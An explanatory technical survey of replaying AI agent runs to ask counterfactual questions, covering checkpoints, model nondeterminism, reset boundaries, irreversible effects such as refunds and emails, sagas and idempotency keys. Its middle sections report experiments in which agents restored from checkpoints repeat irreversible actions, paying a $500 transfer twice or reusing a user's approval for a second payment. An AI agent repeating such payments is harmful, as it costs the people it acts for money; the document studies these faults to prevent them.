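# External services, irreversible effects and other actors as limits on replaying AI agents

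## How replay answers a counterfactual question, and what it requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as a database lookup or an instruction to refund a payment, that ordinary software runs and returns a result for. The agent's environment consists of the databases, files and running programs that these calls can read or change, and the environment state is their condition at a given moment. A run's trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results, from the first instruction to the end of the task.

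A log of the trajectory shows what the agent did, but not what would have followed from a different action, which an investigator needs to know to say which step caused a failure. Replay lets the investigator test this by restoring an earlier state of the run and executing onward from it, with or without a change. This requires a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state at one step, and a reset, which returns the environment to that state. Each continuation from a restored state is a branch. The factual branch keeps the agent's original action, and a counterfactual branch replaces it.

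Having a person or a model read the log and name the decisive step takes fewer resources than replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that such a label cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. These labels have also been inaccurate when checked against known answers. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a best accuracy of about 14% for picking the responsible step on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs.

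### A refund, and the replacement that nobody offered

Suppose an online shop runs a service agent, and a customer writes that a $120 coffee grinder arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, refunds the $120 through a payment provider, emails the customer to confirm, and closes the ticket. The shop's manager later asks what would have happened if the agent had offered a replacement first. The customer might have accepted, so that the shop kept the sale, or might have refused, in which case the offer would only have delayed the refund.

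Shah's notation fits the case. A trajectory is

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is all the information available to the agent when it chooses its k-th action: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the messages so far. The agent draws the action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), a probability distribution over possible actions, so the same state can lead to different actions. The observation oₖ is the result the tool returns. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1, assigned by a rule the investigator chooses. In the shop example, a₁ is the order lookup, a₂ the policy lookup, a₃ the refund, a₄ the email and a₅ the closing of the ticket. Here y is 1 if the run ends with the complaint settled and the sale intact, and 0 otherwise. The actual run scored 0.

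The manager's question is then an intervention, do(a₃ := offer a replacement). In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, "do" means setting one variable by hand and letting the variables that depend on it respond. Steps 1 and 2 stay as they were, the offer takes the place of the refund, and the agent chooses every later action again. Because the policy is random, each continuation gives only one sample of the outcome. Running K continuations gives an estimate of the distribution P(y | do(a₃ := offer a replacement)).

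Forcing an action is one of five operations in Shah's system. The others replace an observation, edit the agent's message history, swap in a different model from step k onward, or redraw the action at step k from the unchanged policy. Redrawing tests how much the outcome depended on a step. But redrawing an early action also redraws every action after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the decisive step was redrawn too. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still has a detectable effect, and treats it as the point where the run became committed to its outcome. For failures that need two wrong steps together, the system instead averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the others (the Shapley value). On an artificial three-step case with two jointly responsible steps, this method gave shares of 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0. Their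 sum was 0.909, and the exact figure was 0.91.

These tests used artificial causal models, and the demonstrations used mocked tools, which are scripted imitations that return prepared answers. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. The refund and the email are both side effects, so the method can be used to state the manager's question but not yet to answer it.

### This ticket, or tickets like it

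"What would have happened?" can mean two things. The manager may want to know how this customer's complaint would have ended if the agent had offered a replacement and every chance event that afternoon had stayed the same. Deciding whether this particular refund was a mistake requires that answer. Or the manager may want to know how often complaints end well when the agent offers a replacement at this point in such a conversation, which is enough for a policy decision.

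Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how far apart the answers can lie. Write u for the random draws that enter a run. The average effect lets every later step use fresh draws. The single-run effect keeps the draws of the factual run and changes only the one action. Mahale compares them on a chain of four steps:

- Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that influence nothing.
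- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that returns 0 or 1.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and inverts it otherwise.
- The outcome is the mean of steps 1 and 3.

In the factual run, the retrieval returned 1, the tool call copied it, and the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval with fresh randomness lowers the expected outcome to 0.5, an effect of −0.5. Redrawing the irrelevant flip at step 0 also gives −0.5, because the later retrieval is redrawn too. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal on every run of this chain. Holding the factual draws fixed gives the irrelevant flip an effect of exactly 0 and leaves the retrieval's effect at −0.5.

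When the draws are fixed, a zero effect in one run doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call inverts the retrieved value. The two paths from the retrieval to the outcome then cancel, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval's effect in such a run is exactly zero, although its direct contribution has a size of 0.25.

An experimenter who controls a language model's sampling can hold its random draws fixed. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can choose each token by adding an independent random number, called a Gumbel variable, to each candidate's log-probability and picking the candidate with the largest sum. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this method to infer the random numbers behind an observed sentence, then regenerate the sentence with the same numbers after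 a change to the model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the idea to an agent and its environment, keeping the randomness fixed while editing the user's request.

However, shared noise is less effective at keeping the branches alike as they drift apart. When the next-token probabilities in two branches differ by 0.18 in total variation (the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal), Mahale finds that the best possible scheme makes the branches pick the same token 82% of the time. A simpler scheme that feeds the same random number to both gets a match 41% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and can fall below 1% with a large vocabulary. These results are for artificial distributions, but they show that "the same randomness" has no unique meaning once the contexts differ. Nobody can record the noise for a customer or a live service,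 so real data may only put bounds on the answer for a single case.

Many experiments rely on averages over repeated runs. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents should save checkpoints, the experimenters could not control the model's seed, so the difference between two matched branches could change sign from one pair to the next. They repeated the unstable comparisons. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, runs four branches from each checkpoint and raises the number to sixteen when the result is close.

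### Exact replay, and replay in distribution

The two questions require different standards of replay. In exact replay, running the same deterministic policy with the same random draws from the restored state produces a continuation bit-for-bit identical to the original. Replay in distribution requires only that independent draws produce the same spread of continuations from the restored state as from the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tie exact replay to claims about a single path and replay in distribution to claims about averages, which need repeated continuations and a control group. *RESCUE* tests for exact replay by switching off random disturbances and checking that a restored run reproduces the original continuation before anyone interprets its branches.

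The first obstacle to exact replay is the agent's own model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so all of the variation between runs came from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly. The models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation and ran at temperature 1.0, which leaves the usual randomness in token choice, so the figures don't show how much today's agents vary.

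Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, usually does not make a hosted model's output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly changes the result, which can change the choice between two nearly equally probable tokens. The laboratory sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

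With batch-invariant routines, whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. However, a test load that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 on the faster of two deterministic versions. Later work has reduced the overhead to about 34% in one widely used serving system, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Such routines supplement a fixed seed rather than replace it, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens and the routines control the underlying arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Mahale adds that the outputs stop matching if the graphics processor or software version changes.

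An experimenter can usually meet all these requirements only by running the model rather than renting access to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model behind another company's interface, and none of four comparable pairs of calls matched. On a serving path that they controlled, all 34 pairs matched. The sample of four was small, and the test ran at temperature 1.0 with a seed that the provider may have ignored. Whatever caused the mismatches, a replay could not have relied on those calls to reproduce the original outputs.

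Replay in distribution is still possible for anyone who can run enough repetitions, but repetition only averages out scatter and does not remove an error that pushes every branch the same way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training coding agents, tested averaging by replacing some replayed results with random draws from earlier reruns. Averaging two counterfactual samples instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of task success. The noise in that test was roughly symmetric, and the paper warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. A faulty restoration is likely to produce such a shift because every branch inherits it.

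### What a checkpoint has to hold

The state sₖ in Shah's notation covers only what the agent sees. The environment has its own state, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide into the environment state proper, such as the rows of the shop's order database, and the process state, such as open files and the positions of random-number generators. The transcript contains neither. Liu and Li (2026) say more generally, in their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, that replay cannot rebuild hidden state, irreversible operations or changing external services from text history alone.

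Designers choose what to save. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), tools that save only files lose the memory of running programs, while tools that save only memory need a separate disk snapshot, and nothing keeps the two synchronized. Saving both takes time. E2B, a commercial sandbox, took about 1.1 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.4 seconds to restore it, whereas a baseline that copied files and then reran the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore.

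*SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, avoids having to restore memory by forbidding background processes. Every command finishes before the turn ends, so everything that lasts is on disk, and a restore starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. Each branch writes to its own layer on top of those files, so one branch can't interfere with another by changing its conditions or outcome.

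A reset can also fail without raising an error. While testing AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied a saved database file back into place, but the program kept using a copy it already held in memory. They found the fault by comparing digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the data.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, build such comparisons into every branch. Their benchmark starts different agents from 129 checkpoints, each taken just after an agent's own mistake, and checks recorded tool results, database values and digests before the new agent may act. Where the task includes a customer, a language model plays the customer and generates new replies in each branch. Playback would return the recorded replies instead, which may make no sense once the conversation has changed. Dokme and colleagues also note that the replay of a finished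 continuation can diverge when a command depends on the network, and they count any outcome that depends on such a divergence as unverified.

### Replay where everything can be restored

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built OpsWorld, an environment without these difficulties. It resembles the coffee-grinder shop and simulates the back office of an online retailer, with customers, orders, refunds, support tickets, stock in three warehouses and an outbox for email. Its entire state is one data structure, and every tool gives the same result when the state and the request are the same. A program compares the final state with the correct one, down to the cent for refunds, so no model has to judge the outcome.

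The benchmark measures how well a model can diagnose another agent's failure. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. To restore the state before that step, the software starts from the initial state, executes every earlier recorded action again and checks that each observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. It then executes the replacement, shows the original agent the result and lets it continue alone. It does this five times.

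The success rate of those five continuations would be a misleading score, because agents sometimes recover simply from being restarted. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo: the same restoration at the same step, followed by the agent's original action and five fresh continuations. With Y equal to 1 for a success and K = 5, the score of replacing action aₖ by a′ is

score(k, a′) = (1/K) Σⱼ Yⱼ(k, a′) − (1/K) Σⱼ Yⱼ(k, aₖ)

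The correction is large, because 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when the software picked a step at random and changed nothing. This was true even though the benchmark's makers had already removed failures that the agent often repaired when restarted at its first irreversible action, leaving a set of 62. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 diagnosing models, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over this placebo, with a margin of about eleven points either way, but its lead over the other models was not statistically reliable.

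In one of the 62 failures, which resembles the running example, an agent handling a late-delivery complaint issued several refunds and then, at step 43, sent the customer an email that lacked required content. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models replaced that email. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, against one in five for the placebo, a gain of 80 points. Another model identified step 42 as the error and changed a refund of €2.66 to €12.26. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of five did for the placebo at step 42, so the change scored −60. The placebo results plausibly differ because a restart at step 42 lets the agent write the email afresh, whereas a restart at step 43 begins by sending the faulty one. Each factual branch is therefore a baseline only for the step where it restarts, since moving the restart by a single action can change the success rate.

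The environment here replays exactly, but the agents ran at temperature 0.7, so their behavior replays only in distribution. This is enough to estimate an average effect. The study's scope is narrow, since it covers one simulated business and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Twenty-four restored states

OpsWorld contains no hidden randomness, which makes its restorations easy to trust. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined what happens when an environment does. They propose that any study using replay should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which continuations from a restored state agree with a reference continuation when a fixed test policy drives both. None of the earlier methods they reviewed comes with one. Shah's system includes a similar measure, of how often replayed actions match, but Shah gives no figure for it.

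They ran their experiment on AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated planning tasks, and added their own snapshot software. A fixed script, rather than a language model, supplied the correct actions and tried again whenever a tool failed. The tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. At 24 points the experimenters took a snapshot, restored it, and compared the continuation with that of the live run. They confirmed each restoration with a hash, a fingerprint that changes if any saved item changes. With random failures switched off, every state they tried had passed this check.

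| Comparison, out of 24 states | Differed at 5% tool failures | Differed at 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the live run, random-stream position also restored | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by executing the earlier actions again, with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The cause is the random-number generator, which produces a fixed sequence determined by its starting seed. The program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose the shop's test environment uses these numbers to decide whether a refund call fails. The live run has used six numbers by the time the agent reaches the refund, so it takes the seventh. The snapshot holds the orders, the ticket and the conversation, but not how many numbers have been used. A copy restored in a freshly seeded process therefore takes the first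 number, and the refund may fail where it originally succeeded. The hash cannot reveal this because it covers only what the snapshot contains.

Comparing copies with one another misses the fault for the same reason. Every copy starts from the same wrong place in the sequence, so all five take the same numbers and agree. Only a comparison with a run that went through the earlier steps, either the live run or one rebuilt from the beginning, can expose the fault. Fixed seeds made it harder to see. In an earlier version of the experiment without them, the five copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have alerted anyone who looked. ReplayRCA's check is sounder because it executes the original actions again and compares the results with the original record.

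How much harm the fault does depends on the question. Two branches from identical copies share the same wrong random numbers, so comparing them can still be fair as a statement about the restored state. But neither branch can be treated as a continuation of the run that actually happened. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's data, the rates of divergence from that run (38% and 83%) were close to what two unrelated random sequences would have produced (45% and 84%).

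The final grade stayed the same in all 24 states because the script retried each tool until it worked. An investigator who compared only outcomes would therefore have reported a perfect replay. A language model might respond to an unexpected failure by choosing another route instead of retrying, and nobody has yet measured how often this kind of fault changes a model's behaviour. The repair shows only that the snapshot held everything this script's continuations depended on, not that it was complete.

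### The reset boundary

The experimenters could save the missing stream position once they knew about it, because it was inside their own computer. Experimenters can't restore some other parts of the world, even when they know about them. The reset boundary separates the state an experimenter can restore from everything else.

In the shop, a checkpoint taken just before the refund can hold the conversation, the open ticket, the order database, the running programs and their random streams. If the manager's engineers restore all of it correctly, the shop's database will show a broken grinder and no refund, but the payment provider's ledger will still show $120 returned, and the confirmation email will still be in the customer's inbox. The refund and the email are external effects, which are changes the agent caused beyond the reset boundary. Running the factual branch would call the payment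 provider again and could refund the customer twice.

What can be restored depends on who is experimenting. The payment provider could restore a test copy of its own ledger, but the shop could not. If the shop rents its language model, it doesn't control the model either, and the version that made the original choice may no longer exist. The shop also can't undo other people's actions. Another customer may have bought the last grinder in stock since the original run, in which case the replacement that was available then would be gone.

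In the counterfactual branch, the agent offers a replacement and the next observation has to be the customer's answer, which is harder to restore than a ledger. The real customer has already received the refund and read the email, so their answer now would not be evidence of what they would have said with a broken grinder and no refund. OpsWorld does not have this problem because it has no customers who reply, and its agents are told that nobody will answer questions.

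## Payments, emails and other effects that survive a reset

The refund and the confirmation email are both outside the shop's reset boundary. The agent's memory is much easier to reset. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that change course mid-task, distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but whether the world can be rolled back depends on the actions that changed it. The shop could try to recover the $120, but it can't undo the email once the customer has read it.

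### What remains after the best available undo

An effect is irreversible to the extent that something of it remains after the best available undo. Let W be the world as it would be if the effect had never happened, and W′ the world after the effect and its undo. Comparing the two gives three classes:

- An effect is exactly reversible if W′ and W match in everything that later events could depend on.
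- An effect is compensable if a new action offsets it but leaves a record or a cost. A refund cancels a card charge in money, but the ledger then holds two entries where there would have been none.
- An effect is informative if a person or organization outside has learned something from it. A later message can correct what they learned but can't remove it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the undo can already write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition. The paper's scheme has five classes, including one for actions with no effect and one for effects that only a human or an outside process can reverse.

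| Effect | Best available undo | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file in the agent's workspace | Write back a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody missed the file | Exactly reversible |
| Card charge | Refund | Two ledger entries, perhaps a fee | Compensable |
| Email sent but unread | Recall, if the recipient's mail system allows it | Server logs, perhaps a notification | Uncertain |
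| Email that the recipient has read | Correction | Knowledge of both messages | Informative |
| Spent single-use token | New approval and a new token | A record of two approvals | Compensable at most |

A deleted file is the easiest effect to reverse. *DeltaBox* returns an agent's files and process memory to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. But on a live system that other people use, even an exact restoration can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested files that somebody else had edited after the agent, and restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares the original with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. The merge suits someone repairing a live system, but an investigator running a replay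 wants the file as it stood at the checkpoint, without later edits, and so has to work on a separate copy.

The unread email is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. This is a sensible default, since a sender rarely knows whether someone has looked at a message. But if the shop could confirm that the email was deleted before anyone saw it, little would remain that could affect the customer's next reply. The spent token is irreversible by design, because the service must keep a record of its use to prevent a second one. If a service keeps no such record, an agent restored to an earlier state may be able to reuse an old approval for something that nobody approved.

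An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the kind of action. Closing a browser tab destroyed unsaved text in a plain text box in Safari, but in Chromium and Firefox the text came back when the experimenters reopened the tab. None of the three browsers recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call, and one of the two researchers then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model. Of 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original labels and 67 were more severe, partly because the review used different assumptions about whether outsiders might have noticed a change. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't measure the labels' accuracy, but it suggests that labels are of little use unless the assumptions behind them are stated.

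Undo commands can fail to fully restore the earlier state even within one computer. In the same experiments, creating and then dropping a database table with automatic row numbering left behind a new, empty internal table. Undoing a commit in Git, a version-control program, restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge. A replay whose later steps read those markers would start from the wrong state.

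### Output that a system may release only once

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, faced this problem decades before AI agents. They wanted a crashed program to restart from a checkpoint without confusing anyone outside the system. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) call everything that can't roll back "the outside world" in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. For example, a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed.

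Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and crashes before it has saved the withdrawal. It restarts from an earlier checkpoint in which the account still holds the $100, but the cash is gone. To prevent this, the system must save the withdrawal, or enough information to reconstruct it, before it releases the money. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. Before the system sends any output, it must be sure that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. The output therefore has to wait until the save finishes.

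In 1985 Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini proposed optimistic recovery, a method that reduces waiting. Components keep working before their messages are safely stored, while the system tracks which messages depend on which. The system delays only output that leaves it, until every message the output depends on is in permanent storage. The patent on the method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* (Google Patents), assumes that each component is deterministic, meaning that the same state and messages always produce the same behavior, which is not true of a language model served by another company.

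Replay conflicts with output commit even when the model is perfectly repeatable. The rule is meant to ensure that nobody ever needs to return to a state before the released output. To answer the manager's question, the shop has to return to such a state, before the refund happened. Crash recovery uses its log to make the new run match what the outside world has already seen, whereas a counterfactual branch is meant to differ from it.

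One way to avoid the conflict is to never release the output. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, can roll back local changes and holds messages, network requests and other outward effects in a staging area until it commits or discards them. An investigator could run every branch to its end and discard its staged effects. This is enough for a closing email that nobody answers during the run, but not for the refund, because the agent's next step depends on whether the provider accepted it. A staged refund gets no response, so the investigator has to get one from somewhere else.

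### Sagas restore the balance but not the history

Once an effect has gone out, the remaining option is compensation. The standard method is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its side effects. If a step fails, the system runs these operations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

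To compensate for the completed refund, email and ticket closure, the shop would charge the customer $120 again, send a correction and reopen the ticket. The shop can reopen the ticket without anyone's consent, but the new charge needs the customer's agreement and a card that still works, so compensation can fail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. It adds that when several agents act at once, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

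Several systems prepare or record compensating actions while an agent works. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a workflow, and STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a stack of everything that has run. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating operation and fill in its inputs, and a model can get either wrong. RAC works from a log instead. *Agent libOS* (2026), an operating layer for agents, records how far each effect can be rolled back but does not reverse it automatically; any compensation is a new operation that needs its own authorization.

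Compensating actions, which try to undo earlier effects, call for caution because they are external effects themselves. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent that starts a rented cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files worked in all 20 of Yan's test failures, but it would leave such a server running, so the rollback must also send a command to shut it down. Even after the shutdown, the provider still has a record of the server and may charge for the minutes it ran.

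Charging a customer again after a mistaken refund may be good enough for an operator cleaning up the mistake, but it is less satisfactory for replay. Suppose the customer agrees to the new $120 charge and the engineers then run the branch in which the agent offers a replacement. The balance is right, but the provider's records now show a refund followed by a charge, and the customer has read a confirmation and a correction. If the customer refuses the replacement, they might be reacting to the offer or to the earlier confusion.

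### What an idempotency key protects

Careless replay can also repeat effects that came before the step under study. ReplayRCA rebuilds a state by re-executing the earlier actions. This is harmless in a simulated business, but in a live one it would repeat each earlier payment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the earlier model outputs and tool results from a log. It restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests, but it doesn't resend them.

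From the checkpoint onward, the agent makes live calls. The usual protection against repeating an action is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request. When the shop asks for the $120 refund under key K, the payment provider makes the refund and stores K with the result. If the connection breaks and the shop repeats the request under K, the provider returns the stored result instead of making a second refund. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard header for sending the key in web requests. A revision under the same title (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, October 2026) is still a draft.

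A key works well in the factual branch, which repeats the original refund under K, gets the original confirmation and causes no second payment. It fails in a branch that changes the request. Suppose the agent now offers a partial refund of $60. If it sends this under K, the provider may return the old result for $120 or reject the request because it doesn't match. The investigator can't learn from either response how a $60 refund would have gone. If the agent uses a new key, the provider treats the refund as a new request and pays $60 on top of the original $120.

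A language model can also change a request unintentionally. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that conventional software resends a stored request, whereas an agent writes the request again. The second version may differ in wording or content, so a key derived from the first may no longer match.

### A $500 transfer that happened twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what this does to payments. Their example runs as follows:

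1. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob.
2. The agent invents a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer under it.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed response, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework, the software that runs the agent, restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of having paid.
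5. The agent prepares the transfer again and invents a different reference number.
6. The bank finds no earlier transfer under that number and pays again, so that Bob has $1,000.

The experiment ran the coding assistant Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 74% with a restore and as high as about 26% without one, which is still a wide gap. The result covers only one model and one simulated bank. If ordinary software had chosen the reference and saved it in the checkpoint, the second request would have carried the same reference and the bank would have recognized it.

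Zheng and colleagues also collected reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. They found repeated tool calls or stale external state in all 12 frameworks, including duplicate emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a rule they call replay-or-fork. The system logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that change by chance, such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the call has the same intent as a logged one, the system returns the recorded response, which is playback in the terms used here. If the recipient or another meaningful detail differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly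 starts a new branch. They did not test the rule and note that the language model could misclassify a call.

Even if it worked perfectly, the rule would only prevent accidental duplicates and make the factual branch safe to run. A new branch would still use the bank's real ledger, so once the system lets the changed transfer through, real money moves from an account that has already paid $500.

### When the payment and the record get out of step

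In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish five ways that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can go wrong. The checkpoint may omit some of the agent's internal state, or combine parts of it from different moments. The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. The agent may make a different choice the second time. Finally, an external effect may survive even though the restored agent has no record of it.

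Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks, for 1,735 executions, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each execution. A different choice on the second run affected 67.7% of the executions, and missing internal state affected 67.2%. In 11.4%, the outside world had changed in a way that mattered. Unrecorded external effects appeared in only 2.3%, which they attribute to most tasks involving local files, databases and simulated environments. An agent that regularly issues refunds would presumably have a much higher rate.

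Wang and colleagues found that restoring an agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 of the other 60, the cause was a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again, not an external effect. These results call for similar caution, because a language model made the judgments and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions. Neither set of tasks shows how much external effects matter in commerce.

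A case study by Wu and colleagues shows how a single approval can lead to two payments. A workflow in the LangGraph framework checks an invoice and saves the user's approval. The next step sends the payment and then fetches a receipt. LangGraph saves its state only when a step finishes, so if the payment goes through but fetching the receipt fails, the last checkpoint still records the invoice as approved but not paid. The restored agent then uses the user's genuine approval to pay again.

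Changing the order of the action and the record does not remove the gap between them. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the workflow acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, 93 went wrong, because the restored agent treated the action as done when it was not. These are not everyday failure rates, since the failure always came at the worst possible moment.

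A shop's own log, however good, may not show whether the last refund reached the payment provider before a crash. Closing this gap requires the service to take part. *Agent libOS* cites RIFL, a system in which the server saves the change and a record of the request together, so that neither can exist without the other. It also notes that a correctness proof for Microsoft's Durable Functions excludes external calls, because repeated attempts can produce visible duplicates.

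The outside world can also change what a restored instruction means. In another case study, a mail service stored which mailbox the agent had last selected. The agent had prepared a forwarding rule for a test mailbox and later selected a real one to inspect it. After a restore, the agent created the rule again, and the service applied it to the real mailbox. Words such as "now" can cause a similar problem, because a checkpoint preserves the word but not the time it referred to. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs whose meaning depended on when they were used, including 222 uses of "now".

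### Twenty orders and twelve grinders

The problems so far have each involved a single restored run. Estimating an average effect requires many restored runs, and if they share a live service, each run can change the conditions for the next.

Suppose the shop's manager wants to test a purchasing agent on a supplier's live website. The engineers run 20 branches from the same perfectly restored checkpoint, and each branch orders one coffee grinder. The supplier has 12 in stock and nobody else is buying, so the first 12 orders succeed and the last eight branches find the grinder sold out. If the agent always succeeds when the grinder is available, its true success rate in the original situation is 100%, but the experiment gives 60%.

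A comparison between two actions can be even more misleading. Suppose ten branches keep the original action and ten use an equally good alternative. If the ten factual branches run first, all of them succeed but only two of the counterfactual branches do, so the alternative seems to lower success by 80 percentage points. If the two kinds of branch alternate, six of each succeed and the false difference disappears, although both rates are still 60% instead of 100%. A random order also gives a difference of zero on average, but a single experiment would typically be off by about 22 points in either direction.

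Taking turns does not help if the actions use up different amounts of stock. Suppose that in the alternative branches, the agent first asks the supplier a question and then decides not to buy. Only the ten factual branches then need a grinder, and all ten succeed. Their success rate rises from 60% to 100% because the other branches bought nothing. This is interference, which means that the outcome of an action in one branch depends on what other branches do.

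Checks on the agent's own state don't reveal the problem. A replay certificate for these branches would show growing disagreement after the twelfth order even if the engineers had restored every byte on their side. *SPROUT* can give every branch its own files, but not its own copy of the supplier's stock. The shop could cancel each order before starting the next, which works if the supplier returns the grinder to stock at once and no other customer looks at the page in between. Undo can also revert too much. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that undoing one agent's changes in the code editor Cursor reverted the work of unrelated agents.

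### Traces that build up slowly

Stock is at least visible. Many services also keep running assessments of their users, which the experimenter can neither read nor reset.

The simplest example is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may make in a given period. Suppose a supplier's website allows 100 requests a minute and each branch makes eight in its first minute. Twelve branches can start together, but twenty would make 160 requests, and some would get error messages that the original run did not. Running the branches one after another solves this, because most limits expire by themselves.

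Fraud scores outlast the charges that affect them. Payment companies look for unusual patterns, such as a series of identical charges and refunds on one card. The provider might automatically approve the charges from the first ten branches, hold the eleventh for review and then block the account, and the shop's real customers could then have their payments declined. Refunding every charge would not help, and might make the pattern look worse.

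Email has a similar problem with sender reputation. Mail providers judge a sender partly by how recipients have treated its earlier messages. If 20 branches send nearly identical emails and several recipients mark them as spam, a later message may go to the spam folder. The investigator might then blame the wording for the lack of a reply, when the customer never saw the email. People who read the earlier messages will also remember them.

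Even an action that only reads can leave a trace of this kind, since fetching a web page sends a request to somebody else's server. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard around their classes that allows for this. After an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send information out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

An experimenter who has to use a live service can at least check for drift by running the factual branch at the beginning, middle and end of the series. If the unchanged action starts to produce different results, something outside the reset boundary has probably changed, and the comparisons made in between are suspect. Each of these runs also places another order or sends another email, which adds to the traces the check is meant to detect.

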